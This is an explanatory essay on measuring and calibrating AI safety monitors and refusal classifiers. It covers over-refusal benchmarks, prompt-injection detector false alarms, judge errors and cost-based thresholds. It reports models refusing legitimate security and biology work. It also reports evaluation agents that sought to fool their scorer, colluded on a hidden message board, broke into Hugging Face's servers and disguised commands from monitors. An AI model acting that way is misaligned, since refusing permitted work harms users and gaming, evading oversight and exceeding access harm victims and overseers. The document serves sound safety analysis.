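*Door-in-the-Face Requests* describes the older test sets as close to saturated, meaning that recent models make too few errors on them for the results to be informative. But Opus 5 failed to answer almost 24% of the prompts in OR-Bench-Hard, a difficult subset of OR-Bench. A separate classifier blocked 17.4% of the prompts, and the model refused another 6.2%. A developer who saw only the total might retrain the model, even though the classifier blocked nearly three quarters of the unanswered prompts.

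Newer test sets are larger or more specialised. *Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs* (2025) introduces OverBench, a set of 450,000 harmless prompts generated to target the weaknesses of particular models. *RefusalBench* (2026) covers biological research. Under its standard framing, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 92% of requests in the benign tier. For some other models, refusal rates depended heavily on the framing. Amazon Nova Pro refused 0.6% of all prompts, benign or not, under the standard framing and 87% under another.

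Some of the most striking recent evidence comes from researchers who weren't trying to measure refusals:

- *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) found that refusals pulled Fable 5's raw scores down to last place among four models on several benchmarks. It led on the questions it answered. The other three models refused at most 0.4% of the text questions.
- *GlobeBench* (2026), which tests how well models simulate environments in text, recorded refusals on 41% to 80% of items for four Claude models. Nearly all the refusal messages cited restrictions on cyber content.
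- *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 a choice between a sure option and a gamble. In one task it refused 1% of the time when the sure option came first and 89% of the time when the gamble did.

Nobody wrote these questions to provoke refusals, so they are closer to ordinary professional use than XSTest's prompts are. Testers should also vary the wording and order of each case, because the last test would have given either 1% or 89% if it had used one fixed order.

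### Innocent sentences with suspicious words

Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, built a test set called NotInject to find prompt-injection detectors that react to single words. They looked for words much more common in attacks than in ordinary requests, such as "ignore", and had a language model and three people with security expertise remove irrelevant ones. A language model then wrote 339 harmless sentences, split equally among those with one, two and three trigger words. A typical question of this kind is whether a programmer can ignore a warning.

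Meta's PromptGuard flagged 99% of the 339 sentences, none of which were attacks, and ProtectAI v2 flagged 43%. Li and Liu compare ProtectAI's result to random guessing, which is misleading because a detector that never flags anything would get a perfect score on this set. Llama Guard 3 flagged only one sentence, but it caught only 28% of the attacks in a separate test.

Recent papers still report false alarms. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the guard model Granite flagged 1.8% of sentences with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) reports a false-alarm rate of 65.2% on NotInject for a detector trained on two public collections of attacks.

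A detector may score well on NotInject only because its developer trained it on similar sentences. When Shire and Kim added harmless lookalikes to their training data, false alarms almost disappeared on the prompts they had written, but many remained on the security prompts from public collections.

### Why misses are harder to measure

A measured miss rate depends on which attacks the tester collected. With thresholds set to flag 1% of harmless cases, the detector PIGuard caught 95% of the attacks in one benchmark and 2% of those in another. Liu found that PIGuard's developers had trained it on 1,116 examples from the first benchmark. Across the 15 detectors in the study, a detector's rank on one benchmark did not predict its rank on the other. False alarms were more predictable. Detectors that often flagged harmless results in one set of simulated agent tasks usually did so in a second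 set.

Liu also used only fixed attacks, so a detector's miss rate is likely to be higher against attackers who adapt to it.

### Scoring live traffic without acting on it

Test sets never match real use exactly, so developers also use shadow deployment, in which the new monitor scores a copy of live traffic but blocks nothing. After a few weeks, the developer can see how many cases each threshold would have flagged. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report that a jailbreak classifier Anthropic ran this way for a month flagged 0.05% of traffic.

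A flag rate includes correct flags as well as false alarms:

flag rate = base rate × hit rate + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate

If harmful requests are rare, the false-alarm rate can't be much higher than the flag rate, so 0.05% is roughly an upper limit. To find the actual rate, people have to read the flagged cases, or a random sample of them, and decide which were harmless.

To find a monitor's misses, reviewers have to read cases it did not flag. If one unflagged case in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample of 1,000 will probably contain none. Reviewers can search more efficiently by reading a larger share of the cases that scored just below the threshold, then correcting for the uneven sampling. If they read one in ten of those cases and one in 10,000 of the other unflagged cases, each harmful case they find represents about ten cases in the first group or 10,000 in the second. A single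 harmful case found in the second group can therefore greatly change the estimated number of misses.

Shadow deployment cannot show how people will react to the monitor. Attackers who are never blocked have no reason to change their methods, and innocent users have no refusals to work around. An agent also continues after an action the monitor would have blocked, so its later actions may differ from those it would take if the monitor could block it.

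### How many harmless cases are enough

A test with no false alarms can only put an upper limit on the false-alarm rate, and that limit depends on the size of the test. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n independent harmless cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. No false alarms in 3,000 cases therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 0.1%. Showing that it is below 0.05% takes about 6,000 cases without a false alarm.

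Each false alarm in the test increases the number of cases needed:

| False alarms seen | Harmless cases needed to show a rate below 0.1% | Harmless cases needed to show a rate below 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| 1 | 4,750 | 9,500 |
| 2 | 6,300 | 12,600 |
| 5 | 10,500 | 21,000 |

The developer has to set the number of cases in advance, because anyone who keeps adding cases until the result looks good enough will claim success too often.

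Many published tests are much too small to measure rates this low. *PVDetector* (2026) set a threshold to give at most 1% false alarms using 100 harmless queries, but even zero false alarms in 100 queries is compatible with a true rate of almost 3%. In *Safety Reconstructed*, a detector called LLaDA-Guard flagged none of the 339 NotInject sentences, but its true false-alarm rate on such sentences could still be nearly 0.9%.

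The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent. *RefusalBench* reports a 92% refusal rate from 60 answers, with a 95% interval of 82% to 96%. But those answers came from 12 prompts repeated five times each, so the rate for harmless biology questions in general is considerably more uncertain than the interval suggests.

The developer should choose the threshold on one set of cases and measure the error rates on another. The threshold will partly fit chance features of the cases used to choose it, so error rates measured on those same cases will usually be too low. In *PromptShield*, Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) chose their thresholds on the test data and acknowledge that they should have used separate data.

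### What accuracy and the area under the curve hide

Accuracy is the share of all cases that a monitor gets right. When one request in 1,000 is harmful, a monitor that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate.

The area under the ROC curve avoids this problem, but false-alarm rates below 0.05% take up only 0.05% of the chart's width. A detector that caught nothing in that range would lose at most 0.0005 of the area.

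Jacob and colleagues trained a prompt-injection detector with an area under the curve of 0.998, which looks nearly perfect. The table shows how many attacks it caught at three thresholds, and the last column shows what its precision would be if one request in 1,000 were an attack.

| False-alarm rate | Attacks caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94.8% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 65.3% | 40% |
| 0.05% | 47.5% | 49% |

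At the strictest of these thresholds, the detector misses more than half of the attacks, and about half of its flags are still false alarms.

The area can also rank detectors in the wrong order. *From Detection to Decision* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.5, used as a judge of prompt injections, with Jev, a model trained to give reliable probabilities. GPT-5.5 had the larger area, 0.897 against 0.871, but at a false-alarm rate of 1% it caught 8.4% of the attacks, while Jev caught 12.5%. When the threshold was set so that GPT-5.5 missed no attacks in a calibration set, it flagged 98.6% of the harmless cases.

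An evaluation is more informative if it reports the share of attacks caught at a stated, very low false-alarm rate and the number of harmless cases used to measure that rate.

### When the judge is suspicious too

All these calculations depend on correctly labelled cases. With thousands of cases, the labels often come from another language model, which also makes errors.

In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) tested six automated judges that researchers use to decide whether a jailbreak worked. The judges labelled 730 answers from two datasets that people had already labelled. The best judge, JADES, wrongly counted 5.8% of the failed jailbreaks in one dataset and 3.9% in the other as successes. The judge from JailbreakBench was 85.5% accurate on the second dataset, but its precision was 64.7%. Those figures imply that it counted about 85 of that dataset's 330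 answers as successful jailbreaks, about 30 of which people had labelled as failures.

The human labels also contain mistakes. In the first dataset, three people labelled each answer, and their agreement scored 0.82, where 1 is perfect. Each dataset came from a team that had built one of the six judges, and may share that team's idea of what counts as a jailbreak. JADES did best on both datasets, including the one built by another judge's team, so its lead is probably real.

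If the judge that labels a monitor's test data is too suspicious, a monitor that is also too suspicious can look accurate. Suppose a test has 10,000 harmless requests and 10 harmful ones, and the judge labels all the harmful requests correctly but also labels 100 harmless ones as harmful. A monitor that flags the same 110 requests appears to make no errors, although its true false-alarm rate is 1%. A second monitor that flags only the 10 harmful requests makes no errors, but it appears to miss 100 of 110 harmful requests, or 91%. A developer who trusted these labels would choose the first monitor, or lower the second one's threshold until it made the same mistakes as the judge.

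This is most likely when the judge and the monitor come from the same model or learned from the same examples. Using judges from different model families helps reveal the problem. Al Hasan and Biswas's two judges agreed closely about refusals but not about harm. One judge found harmful content in 0.11% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to toxic prompts in one benchmark, and the other found it in 1.12%.

People should also check a sample of the labels without seeing what the monitor decided. Shire and Kim had a second person relabel 200 of their harmless prompts this way, and the two people disagreed on only one. The 95% interval for the rate of such errors is 0.1% to 2.8%. Errors at that rate would make little difference to a measured false-alarm rate of 31%, but they could prevent a developer from showing a rate of 0.05%. If just one of 2,000 cases labelled harmless were really an attack, even a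 perfect monitor would appear to have a false-alarm rate of 0.05%.

At such low rates, there are few apparent false alarms, so people can read every one. But if they check only those, they will correct only the labels that count against the monitor. They also need to check some of the cases that the judge and the monitor both labeled harmful, since any false alarms they share would be among them.

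## What false alarms and misses cost

An operator can't judge from error rates alone whether a monitor is too suspicious. Flagging 1% of harmless requests would be far too strict for a service that writes birthday poems, but it might be well worth it for one that answers questions about dangerous viruses. The operator also needs to know how much harm each false alarm or miss does and who suffers it, often someone other than the operator.

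### Annoyed users

The mildest harm from a false alarm is irritation. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, had 480 people in the United States put requests to chatbots and rate the replies. Each request came with a motive for the participant to imagine. For example, someone asking for classic jokes might be compiling a light-hearted book or wanting to turn the jokes against a particular group. The chatbot refused flatly, refused with reasons, refused but offered something related, gave a partial answer, or answered in full.

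Flat refusals got the worst ratings, especially for helpfulness, satisfaction and willingness to use the chatbot again. Partial answers lowered the positive ratings less than half as much, and the other two kinds of refusal fell in between. Developers can therefore make false alarms less harmful even if they can't reduce how often they happen. Few developers do this. The nine language models that Zheng and colleagues tested seldom gave partial answers, and the reward models that developers use to score answers during training often ranked them last.

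Partial answers may be worse for users than the ratings in a study by Zheng and colleagues suggest. The study defines a partial answer as a reply that seems cooperative but is deliberately vague, and that never mentions holding anything back. Participants only had to rate these replies. Someone who needed the answer to repair a server would find out later that it was useless, and might not know why.

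An operator also can't use the ratings to identify which refusals were mistakes. Participants playing a malicious user, faced with a chatbot that refused only harmful requests, resented its refusals more than participants playing an innocent user resented wrongful ones, so an angry complaint is poor evidence that the user was innocent. Because the participants were playing a part, their stated willingness to return shows which replies people dislike most but not how many customers an operator would lose by refusing.

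### Defenders under attack

A refusal does more harm when the user has little time. In the student cyber-defence competition that Campbell and colleagues studied, the models refused most often on some of the most urgent tasks. They refused 43.8% of requests about hardening a system (closing weaknesses in its configuration), 34.3% of those about analysing malware and 18.9% of those about responding to an incident. They refused no requests about reading logs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of all requests, GPT-4o refused 10.2% and Llama 3.3 refused 6.6%.

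Students' explanations seemed to make refusals more likely. The models refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they were authorised or taking part in the competition, compared with 11.6% of the rest. When the researchers removed these statements, the refusal rate for the same tasks fell to 13.7%. Attackers often falsely claim authority, so the models may have learned to treat such claims as a warning sign. But some of the drop could be chance, because the researchers describe rewriting prompts that a model had already refused, and a model may answer the same prompt on a second try.

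Campbell and colleagues call their refusal rates upper bounds, but their own check doesn't support this. They used software that identified refusals by looking for stock phrases. In a sample of 200 answers, the software counted 50% as refusals, while people counted 35%. But the software had flagged only 12.2% of the full set, so the sample must have contained a much larger share of apparent refusals. The software and the people agreed on 80% of the sample, which implies that the software wrongly flagged about 35 answers and missed about five refusals among the 100 answers it didn't flag. At those error rates, the false flags and missed refusals in the full set would nearly cancel out, leaving the overall refusal rate at about 12%. This estimate is rough because it rests on so few missed refusals.

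A person who gets a refusal can rephrase the question or do the work by hand. An AI agent working alone may stop, or report that it has secured a system when it hasn't. Campbell and colleagues did not test agents, but they point out that operators usually tell a security agent it is authorised, a kind of statement that was associated with more refusals.

The models in that study date from 2024, but newer models have the same problem. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, an account of the company's later report on its July 2026 break-in, Claude Opus and Fable refused to help its investigators. Their guardrails treated analyzing an exploit the same as launching one. Hugging Face estimates that AI analysis took hours where the usual methods would have taken days. A company with no other model to use would have lost that time while still working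 out which passwords the intruder had stolen.

In *The safety penalty*, Bianco (2026) uses the title phrase for the friction defenders face when guardrails block legitimate security work. Bianco writes for Talos, the threat research group of Cisco, which sells security products and has a commercial interest in companies worrying about their defences. The article argues that refusals delayed Hugging Face's response but doesn't estimate by how long. Its most useful advice is for security teams to record how often their models refuse, since few organisations have that figure and none can estimate the cost of its false alarms without it.

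### Users who go elsewhere

Fortune (2026) observed that Hugging Face's switch to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, attracted even more attention than the attack. The company also benefited from running the model itself, because the stolen credentials in its logs stayed on its own systems. It stressed that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

Nobody has yet reliably estimated how many users leave because of refusals. One well-documented switch doesn't establish a trend. Zheng and colleagues measured only what people said about using a chatbot again, and companies have other reasons to run their own models, such as privacy and price.

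Refused users can switch to another model, which affects the cost of both false alarms and misses. When an innocent user leaves, the developer loses a customer and can no longer monitor what that person does. When an attacker leaves, the refusal prevents only the harm that the attacker's next model can't help cause. Bianco argues that attackers rarely need a jailbreak because they can choose a model that doesn't refuse them. If that model were just as capable, refusing would protect almost nobody. A refusal can prevent more harm the further the refusing model is ahead of the alternatives, so the cost of a miss has to be re-estimated as freely available models improve.

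### False accusations

A false alarm can also damage someone's reputation, particularly if it leads to a lockout or a report to the authorities. People are normally slow to accuse each other, and *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an algorithm changes that. The researchers collected a true and a false statement about weekend plans from each of 768 people and trained a language model to tell them apart. The model was right 67% of the time, catching 81% of the lies but also labeling 47% of the true statements as lies.

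Another 2,040 people each judged one statement. They knew that half the statements were lies and that an accusation could cost the author a bonus, and they earned 50p for a correct judgment. One group had no help, a second saw the algorithm's verdict automatically, a third could buy the verdict for 5p, and a fourth could try to buy it but never received it.

People accused 19% of writers of lying when they had no lie-detection algorithm, and 30% when everyone saw its verdict. When the algorithm classified a statement as a lie, 85% of the people who had chosen to buy the verdict made the accusation, compared with 40% of those who saw it without asking. The buyers may have trusted the algorithm more. They do not seem to have been unusually accusatory by nature, because people who tried to buy the verdict and didn't get it accused only slightly more often than people who never asked for it,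 a difference that could be due to chance.

A higher accusation rate isn't necessarily a higher rate of false accusations. The published percentages imply the following results for every 100 statements, of which 50 were true:

| Who judged | Accusations | Correct accusations | False accusations |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without the algorithm | 19.2 | 7.8 | 11.4 |
| People who all saw its verdict | 30.4 | 18.4 | 12.0 |
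| People who could buy its verdict | 31.8 | 16.3 | 15.5 |
| The algorithm alone | 63.9 | 40.4 | 23.5 |

Showing everyone the algorithm's verdict more than doubled the number of correct accusations and hardly changed the number of false ones. Letting people buy the verdict seems to have led to more false accusations, 79 against 58 in the group without help, although that difference is close to what chance could produce. The algorithm alone would have falsely accused about twice as many authors as unaided people did. People's reluctance to accuse kept many of its mistakes from becoming false accusations, a protection that is missing when a monitor acts on its own verdicts.

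The judges could not know how far to trust the algorithm because nobody had told them it was 67% accurate, as *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), another study of AI lie detection, points out. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) did tell their 373 participants how accurate the AI was. Each participant assessed ten statements with predictions from a fictitious model described as right either 54% or 89% of the time. Participants followed the more accurate model more closely, but the more confident a prediction was, the further they moved away from it, especially when it accused someone of lying.

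This experiment was not a replication, but its results are consistent with the finding that most people reject an accusation they didn't ask for. Loconte and colleagues also found that people's adjustments either worsened the model's judgments or did not improve them. An operator who relies on human reviewers to catch false accusations should therefore check that they do, since some may accept every accusation they asked for and others may dismiss sound ones. Neither experiment tested professional reviewers, who see many cases and may learn how reliable a monitor is.

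### The attack on Hugging Face

The same break-in that showed the harm refusals can do is also the best recent argument for suspicion. The agents responsible came from an OpenAI test of how well its models could attack software, with some safeguards switched off.

Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined the agents' records at OpenAI's offices. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Many had been given impossible tasks and were looking for ways to fool the program that scored them. They recognised that the attack was out of bounds and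 took part anyway.

In its technical report, OpenAI describes agents running code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtaining credentials and downloading four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or datasets, but it had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in forensic specialists. OpenAI rebuilt part of its own infrastructure and stopped all work with the main model involved.

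OpenAI had weeks of warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm about agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to the hacking evaluation and found that the agents were passing messages, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. A week later, the agents' traffic knocked out an internal service, and responders found that agents had taken control of it. They shut it down and blocked the weaknesses they knew about, but the leaders responsible for incidents did not grasp the significance of the messages. The evaluations resumed on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again the next day, and they broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced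 it.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure both to notice signs and to act on them. International Business Times' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked Hugging Face In July* (2026), citing Reuters, describes evidence that agents were already probing Hugging Face's servers on 13 May, although researchers found no sign that they got in. Hugging Face made a similar mistake during the July attack. According to noze, the company did not raise the priority of its own alert as it should have, so nobody connected the evidence in time.

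A more sensitive detector would not have been enough. Will Anderson notes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that OpenAI had deliberately disabled monitoring systems for these evaluations. On 27 June a detector did raise an alarm, but the staff who received it wanted more evidence before they would stop the run. Their threshold for stopping was too high. Stopping it would have meant losing some test results, which OpenAI could have collected later.

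The important warnings are easy to pick out afterwards. These agents had instructions to hack software, so much of their normal behaviour looked like an attack, and we don't know how many similar alarms led to nothing. But a pause can be worthwhile even if most alarms are false. Suppose each pause costs $50,000 and only one alarm in 100 comes before a serious breach. Pausing for all 100 would cost $5 million, which is worth paying if it prevents a breach that would cost more.

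OpenAI now expects its staff to reason in roughly this way. Responders should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. OpenAI also reports that its current monitor, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That is encouraging, but OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate, and a monitor that alerted staff every day would also have alerted them then. A monitor also depends on the accuracy of the records it checks. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, although the trials were small.

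### "A refusal costs nothing"

People who design safety tests often treat refusal as harmless. Campbell and colleagues point out that widely used benchmarks, including HarmBench, which measures whether models help with dangerous tasks, count every refusal as a success. A defender of this approach might say that refusing to answer a question has never hurt anybody.

That is nearly true when the request is trivial or the user can immediately get the same help elsewhere. Somebody who can't get a joke from one chatbot has lost a few seconds. But the argument assumes that nothing bad happens while the user goes without an answer. An engineer who can't get help securing a server leaves it exposed for longer, and if an attacker finds it in the meantime, the refusal has contributed to the kind of harm it was supposed to prevent.

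The harm from refusing to help defenders is easy to overlook because it leaves little evidence. If an attacker uses a chatbot's answer, investigators may find the conversation and journalists may write about it. But an attack that succeeds because a chatbot didn't answer the defender looks like any other successful attack. A developer that counts only the harm people trace back to its model will therefore underestimate the harm refusals do.

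### Many small costs against one disaster

Critics of strict safeguards sometimes argue that even if each refusal does very little harm, the total harm outweighs that of one rare disaster. Whether they are right depends on how many refusals there are, how much harm each one does, and how bad the disaster would be.

Suppose a safeguard screens 10 million harmless requests a day, and each false alarm wastes $1 of a user's time. At a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, users lose about $1.8 million a year, and at 5% they lose about $180 million. Suppose also that the safeguard is meant to prevent a $1 billion disaster. At the 0.05% rate, it is worth having if it lowers the yearly chance of the disaster by at least 0.18 percentage points. At the 5% rate, it would have to lower that chance by at least 18 points, which is much less plausible.

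The critics assume that small losses to different people can be added up and weighed against a large loss to a few. This is reasonable when both are losses of money or working time, but more controversial when the disaster would kill people, because many would deny that any number of wasted minutes could outweigh a death.

The critics also understate their case by treating refusals as evenly spread across users. Refusals fall repeatedly on people in certain jobs, such as security and biology. A thousand refusals spread over a thousand users are a nuisance, but a researcher who gets most of them can no longer use the tool for their work.

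Refusals do less to prevent a disaster when attackers can find a jailbreak or switch to another model, and they can make a disaster more likely when they block defenders. People who would accept almost any number of refusals to avoid a disaster assume that neither happens. If the disaster is treated as infinitely bad, any chance that an answer would help cause it justifies refusing, but any chance that a refusal would help cause it also justifies answering, so the calculation favours neither.

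Nor should anyone charge the whole cost of a disaster to every miss, because most misses lead to nothing. A better estimate of the average cost is:

cost per miss = chance that serious harm follows × size of the harm × share of it that a block would have prevented

If one missed request in 10,000 leads to a loss of $10 million, and blocking would have prevented half of such losses, the average miss costs $500. The chance of harm is usually the hardest of these numbers to estimate, so an operator can try a high and a low value and see whether the decision changes.

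### A cost worksheet

An operator should fill in a separate worksheet for each kind of request or action, because an average across birthday poems and dangerous viruses would be wrong for both. Each worksheet should also record who bears the harm from each kind of error, because the operator will be tempted to neglect errors that mostly affect others. A company that runs an internal evaluation is delayed by every pause, while a breach may mainly harm people outside the company, so it has a reason to be too relaxed. The developer of a public chatbot has a reason to be too strict, because refusals mostly affect users while the developer is blamed for misuse.

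The figures in the example are invented.

| Entry | How to fill it in | Example: a monitor that can pause an AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per false alarm | Value of the time lost, plus the expected harm from the delay and the expected loss if the user leaves | Two engineers for half an hour at $150 an hour each, plus $1,850 of idle computing: $2,000 |
| Who pays for a false alarm | The user, the people who rely on the user's work, anyone falsely accused, or the operator | The company running the evaluation |
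| Can anyone undo a false alarm? | Yes, if the user can retry or appeal before the delay does harm | Yes, by restarting the run |
| Cost per miss | Chance that serious harm follows × size of the harm × share that a block would have prevented | 1% × $20 million × 80%: $160,000 |
| Who pays for a miss | The victims, and the operator through repairs, legal claims and lost trust | Mostly another company and its users |
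| Can anyone undo a miss? | Consider money, systems, private information and physical harm separately | Partly: the victim can replace passwords and rebuild servers, but can't make stolen data secret again |

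## Calculating the threshold

In the worksheet's example, pausing a harmless evaluation costs $2,000 and missing a harmful one costs $160,000 on average. Suppose the evidence leaves a 1% chance of harm. The expected cost of pausing is 99% of $2,000, or $1,980, and the expected cost of continuing is 1% of $160,000, or $1,600, so the monitor should let the run continue. At a 2% chance, the expected costs are $1,960 for pausing and $3,200 for continuing, so it should pause. The expected costs are equal when the chance of harm is 1 in 81, or about 1.2%.

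### The rule

Call the probability of harm after the evidence q. Flagging a case produces a false alarm with probability 1 − q, and passing it produces a miss with probability q. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

q × cost of a miss > (1 − q) × cost of a false alarm

which rearranges to

q > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the monitor should flag anything more likely than not to be harmful. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, it should flag anything with more than one chance in 1,001 of being harmful. The base rate doesn't appear in this version because q, the probability of harm, already takes it into account.

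Many detectors give a score instead of a probability. By Bayes' rule, the odds q/(1 − q) equal the base-rate odds, p/(1 − p), times the likelihood ratio, which gives the rule in its other form:

flag when likelihood ratio > ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

The likelihood ratio here is for one exact score, not for flags in general. Under this rule, flagging a case requires stronger evidence when harmful cases are rare and weaker evidence when a miss would do great harm. Overestimating the base rate a hundredfold lowers the threshold almost exactly as much as overestimating the harm of a miss a hundredfold.

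Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000) credit the formula to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, who derived it in 1954, and complain in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* that hardly anyone who makes diagnoses uses it. In one of their examples, a radiologist orders further tests when the chance of breast cancer is above 2% instead of 5%. The lower threshold finds 15 more of every 100 cancers but alarms 30 more of every 100 healthy women. In a referral hospital where 32% of patients have cancer, the lower threshold is worthwhile if missing a cancer is more than about four times as bad as a false alarm. In a screening programme where 0.5% have it, missing a cancer would have to be about 400 times as bad.

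Each cost in the formula is the difference between flagging a case and passing it. If catching an attacker also lets the operator close the attacker's account, that benefit belongs in the cost of a miss. If a person reviews every flag, the review costs money even when the flag is correct, so the operator should subtract that expense from the cost of a miss.

Costs can also differ from case to case. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) describes a bank that earns 2% on a legitimate card payment and loses the whole amount of a fraudulent one. Refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, and refusing a fraudulent one gains it $20 by preventing further fraud. With those figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment when the chance of fraud is above about 15%, and a $10,000 payment when it is above about 2%.

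### One million requests

Suppose a service receives one million requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its detector has a d′ of 3, and a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms. The operator would get this ratio from a worksheet like the one above. The simplest unit for measuring both kinds of error is one false alarm.

There are 9,999 harmless requests for each harmful one, so the detector should flag a request when the likelihood ratio is above 9,999 ÷ 1,000, or about 10. With two bell curves of equal width, the likelihood ratio at a score of x is e^(d′x − d′²/2), where x is the distance from the centre of the harmless curve in standard deviations. Setting this equal to 10 and solving for x gives the threshold:

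x = d′/2 + ln(10)/d′ = 1.5 + 0.77 = 2.27

With a threshold of 2.27, the detector flags about 1.17% of the million harmless requests, or 11,700 false alarms. It misses about 23 of the 100 harmful requests. Each miss counts as much as 1,000 false alarms, so the combined harm is equivalent to about 35,000 false alarms. With no detector, all 100 harmful requests would get through, which is equivalent to 100,000 false alarms.

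This detector's low precision, about one correct flag in 150, does not mean that its threshold is too low. Requests that score exactly at the threshold are harmful about once in 1,000 times, the rate at which the benefit of flagging equals the harm done by false flags. Requests that score higher are more likely to be harmful, so raising the threshold would spare some innocent users but do more harm through misses than it prevented.

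The next table shows how the same detector performs with the wrong prior. Each row uses the threshold that would be best if its prior were correct, but the true number of harmful requests is always 100.

| Harmful requests per million that the detector assumes | Likelihood ratio needed for a flag | False alarms | Misses | Total cost | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | – | 0 | 100 | 100,000 | – |
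| 1 (100 times too low) | 1,000 | 70 | 79 | 79,000 | 23% |
| 10 (10 times too low) | 100 | 1,200 | 51 | 53,000 | 4% |
| 100 (correct) | 10 | 11,700 | 23 | 35,000 | 0.65% |
| 1,000 (10 times too high) | 1 | 66,800 | 7 | 73,500 | 0.14% |
| 10,000 (100 times too high) | 0.1 | 233,000 | 1 | 234,000 | 0.04% |
| Flag everything | – | 999,900 | 0 | 999,900 | 0.01% |

A fairly good detector with a prior 100 times too high does more than twice as much damage as no detector. It catches 22 more harmful requests than it would with the correct prior, but also wrongly flags about 221,000 more harmless ones. The row with the highest precision is also a poor choice, because the detector then misses 79 of the 100 harmful requests.

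The prior doesn't have to be exact. If it is wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the total cost rises by only 6% to 8%. But operators' estimates of how many attackers they have are often much less accurate than that, and someone who has mostly seen test sets full of attacks could plausibly be wrong by a factor of 100.

Too much suspicion can cost more than too little here, because flagging everything costs almost a million and passing everything costs 100,000. This may not hold in other cases, but an operator can find out which mistake is potentially worse by comparing the same two costs.

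An operator who is unsure how bad a miss would be has a reason to make the monitor more suspicious. Suppose the operator thinks a miss is equally likely to be as bad as 100 false alarms or 10,000. The best thresholds for those two cases are 3.03 and 1.50. On average a miss is as bad as 5,050 false alarms, and the best threshold for that is 1.73. It produces 42,000 false alarms, compared with 11,700 at the midpoint of the two thresholds, which is again 2.27. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015) found a similar asymmetry in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, using the example of somebody who looks at the sky and decides whether to cycle to work. That person might lose 10 points by getting caught in light rain or 90 in heavy rain, and the best cut-off for the average loss was not midway between the cut-offs for light and heavy rain.

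### What a better detector buys

Once the threshold minimizes the total cost, moving it can only raise that cost. The operator can still reduce it by improving the detector. The next table compares detectors on the same million requests and with the same costs, each at its own best threshold.

| d′ | Best threshold | False alarms | Misses | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.80 | 2,500 | 96 | 99,000 |
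| 2 | 2.15 | 15,700 | 56 | 72,000 |
| 3 | 2.27 | 11,700 | 23 | 35,000 |
| 4 | 2.58 | 5,000 | 8 | 12,700 |
| 5 | 2.96 | 1,500 | 2 | 3,600 |

Raising d′ from 3 to 5 cuts the losses from errors by about 90% and makes both false alarms and misses less frequent. A detector with a d′ of 1 is hardly worth running. It should almost never raise an alert, because its evidence is seldom strong enough to justify one. A low threshold does the most damage when the detector is poor.

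A detector's value also depends on the setting in which it is used. *A decision analysis method for evaluating computer intrusion detection systems* therefore argues against the common advice to judge a detector by its ROC curve alone. The detector with a d′ of 3 saves the service about 65,000 when 100 requests in a million are harmful. If only one in a million were harmful, the same detector, with its threshold reset to the best value for that rate, would save about 140, which may be less than it costs to run.

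### When flagging half of all traffic is right

Now suppose that a miss is as bad as a million false alarms. The required likelihood ratio falls from 10 to 0.01, so the detector should flag a request unless harmless requests are at least 100 times as likely as harmful ones to get that score. This puts the threshold just below the centre of the harmless curve. The detector flags about 514,000 harmless requests and misses a harmful one about once in eight million requests.

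Only about one flag in 5,000 is correct at this threshold, but the detector isn't paranoid in the sense used so far, because the consequences of a miss justify so many false alarms. This threshold costs 634,000, compared with 23 million for keeping the old threshold of 2.27 and 100 million for having no detector. On most services, it would be paranoid.

Real services may not have such costs. If a false alarm costs $1, the average miss would have to do $1 million of harm that a block would have prevented. This would happen, for example, if one miss in 1,000 led to a preventable loss of $1 billion and the rest did no harm. That might be true of requests for help with a dangerous virus, but not of requests about web servers in general. An operator with these costs would also have a strong reason to pay for a better detector. With a d′ of 5, the best threshold would flag 57,000 harmless requests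 instead of 514,000.

### Axelsson's argument

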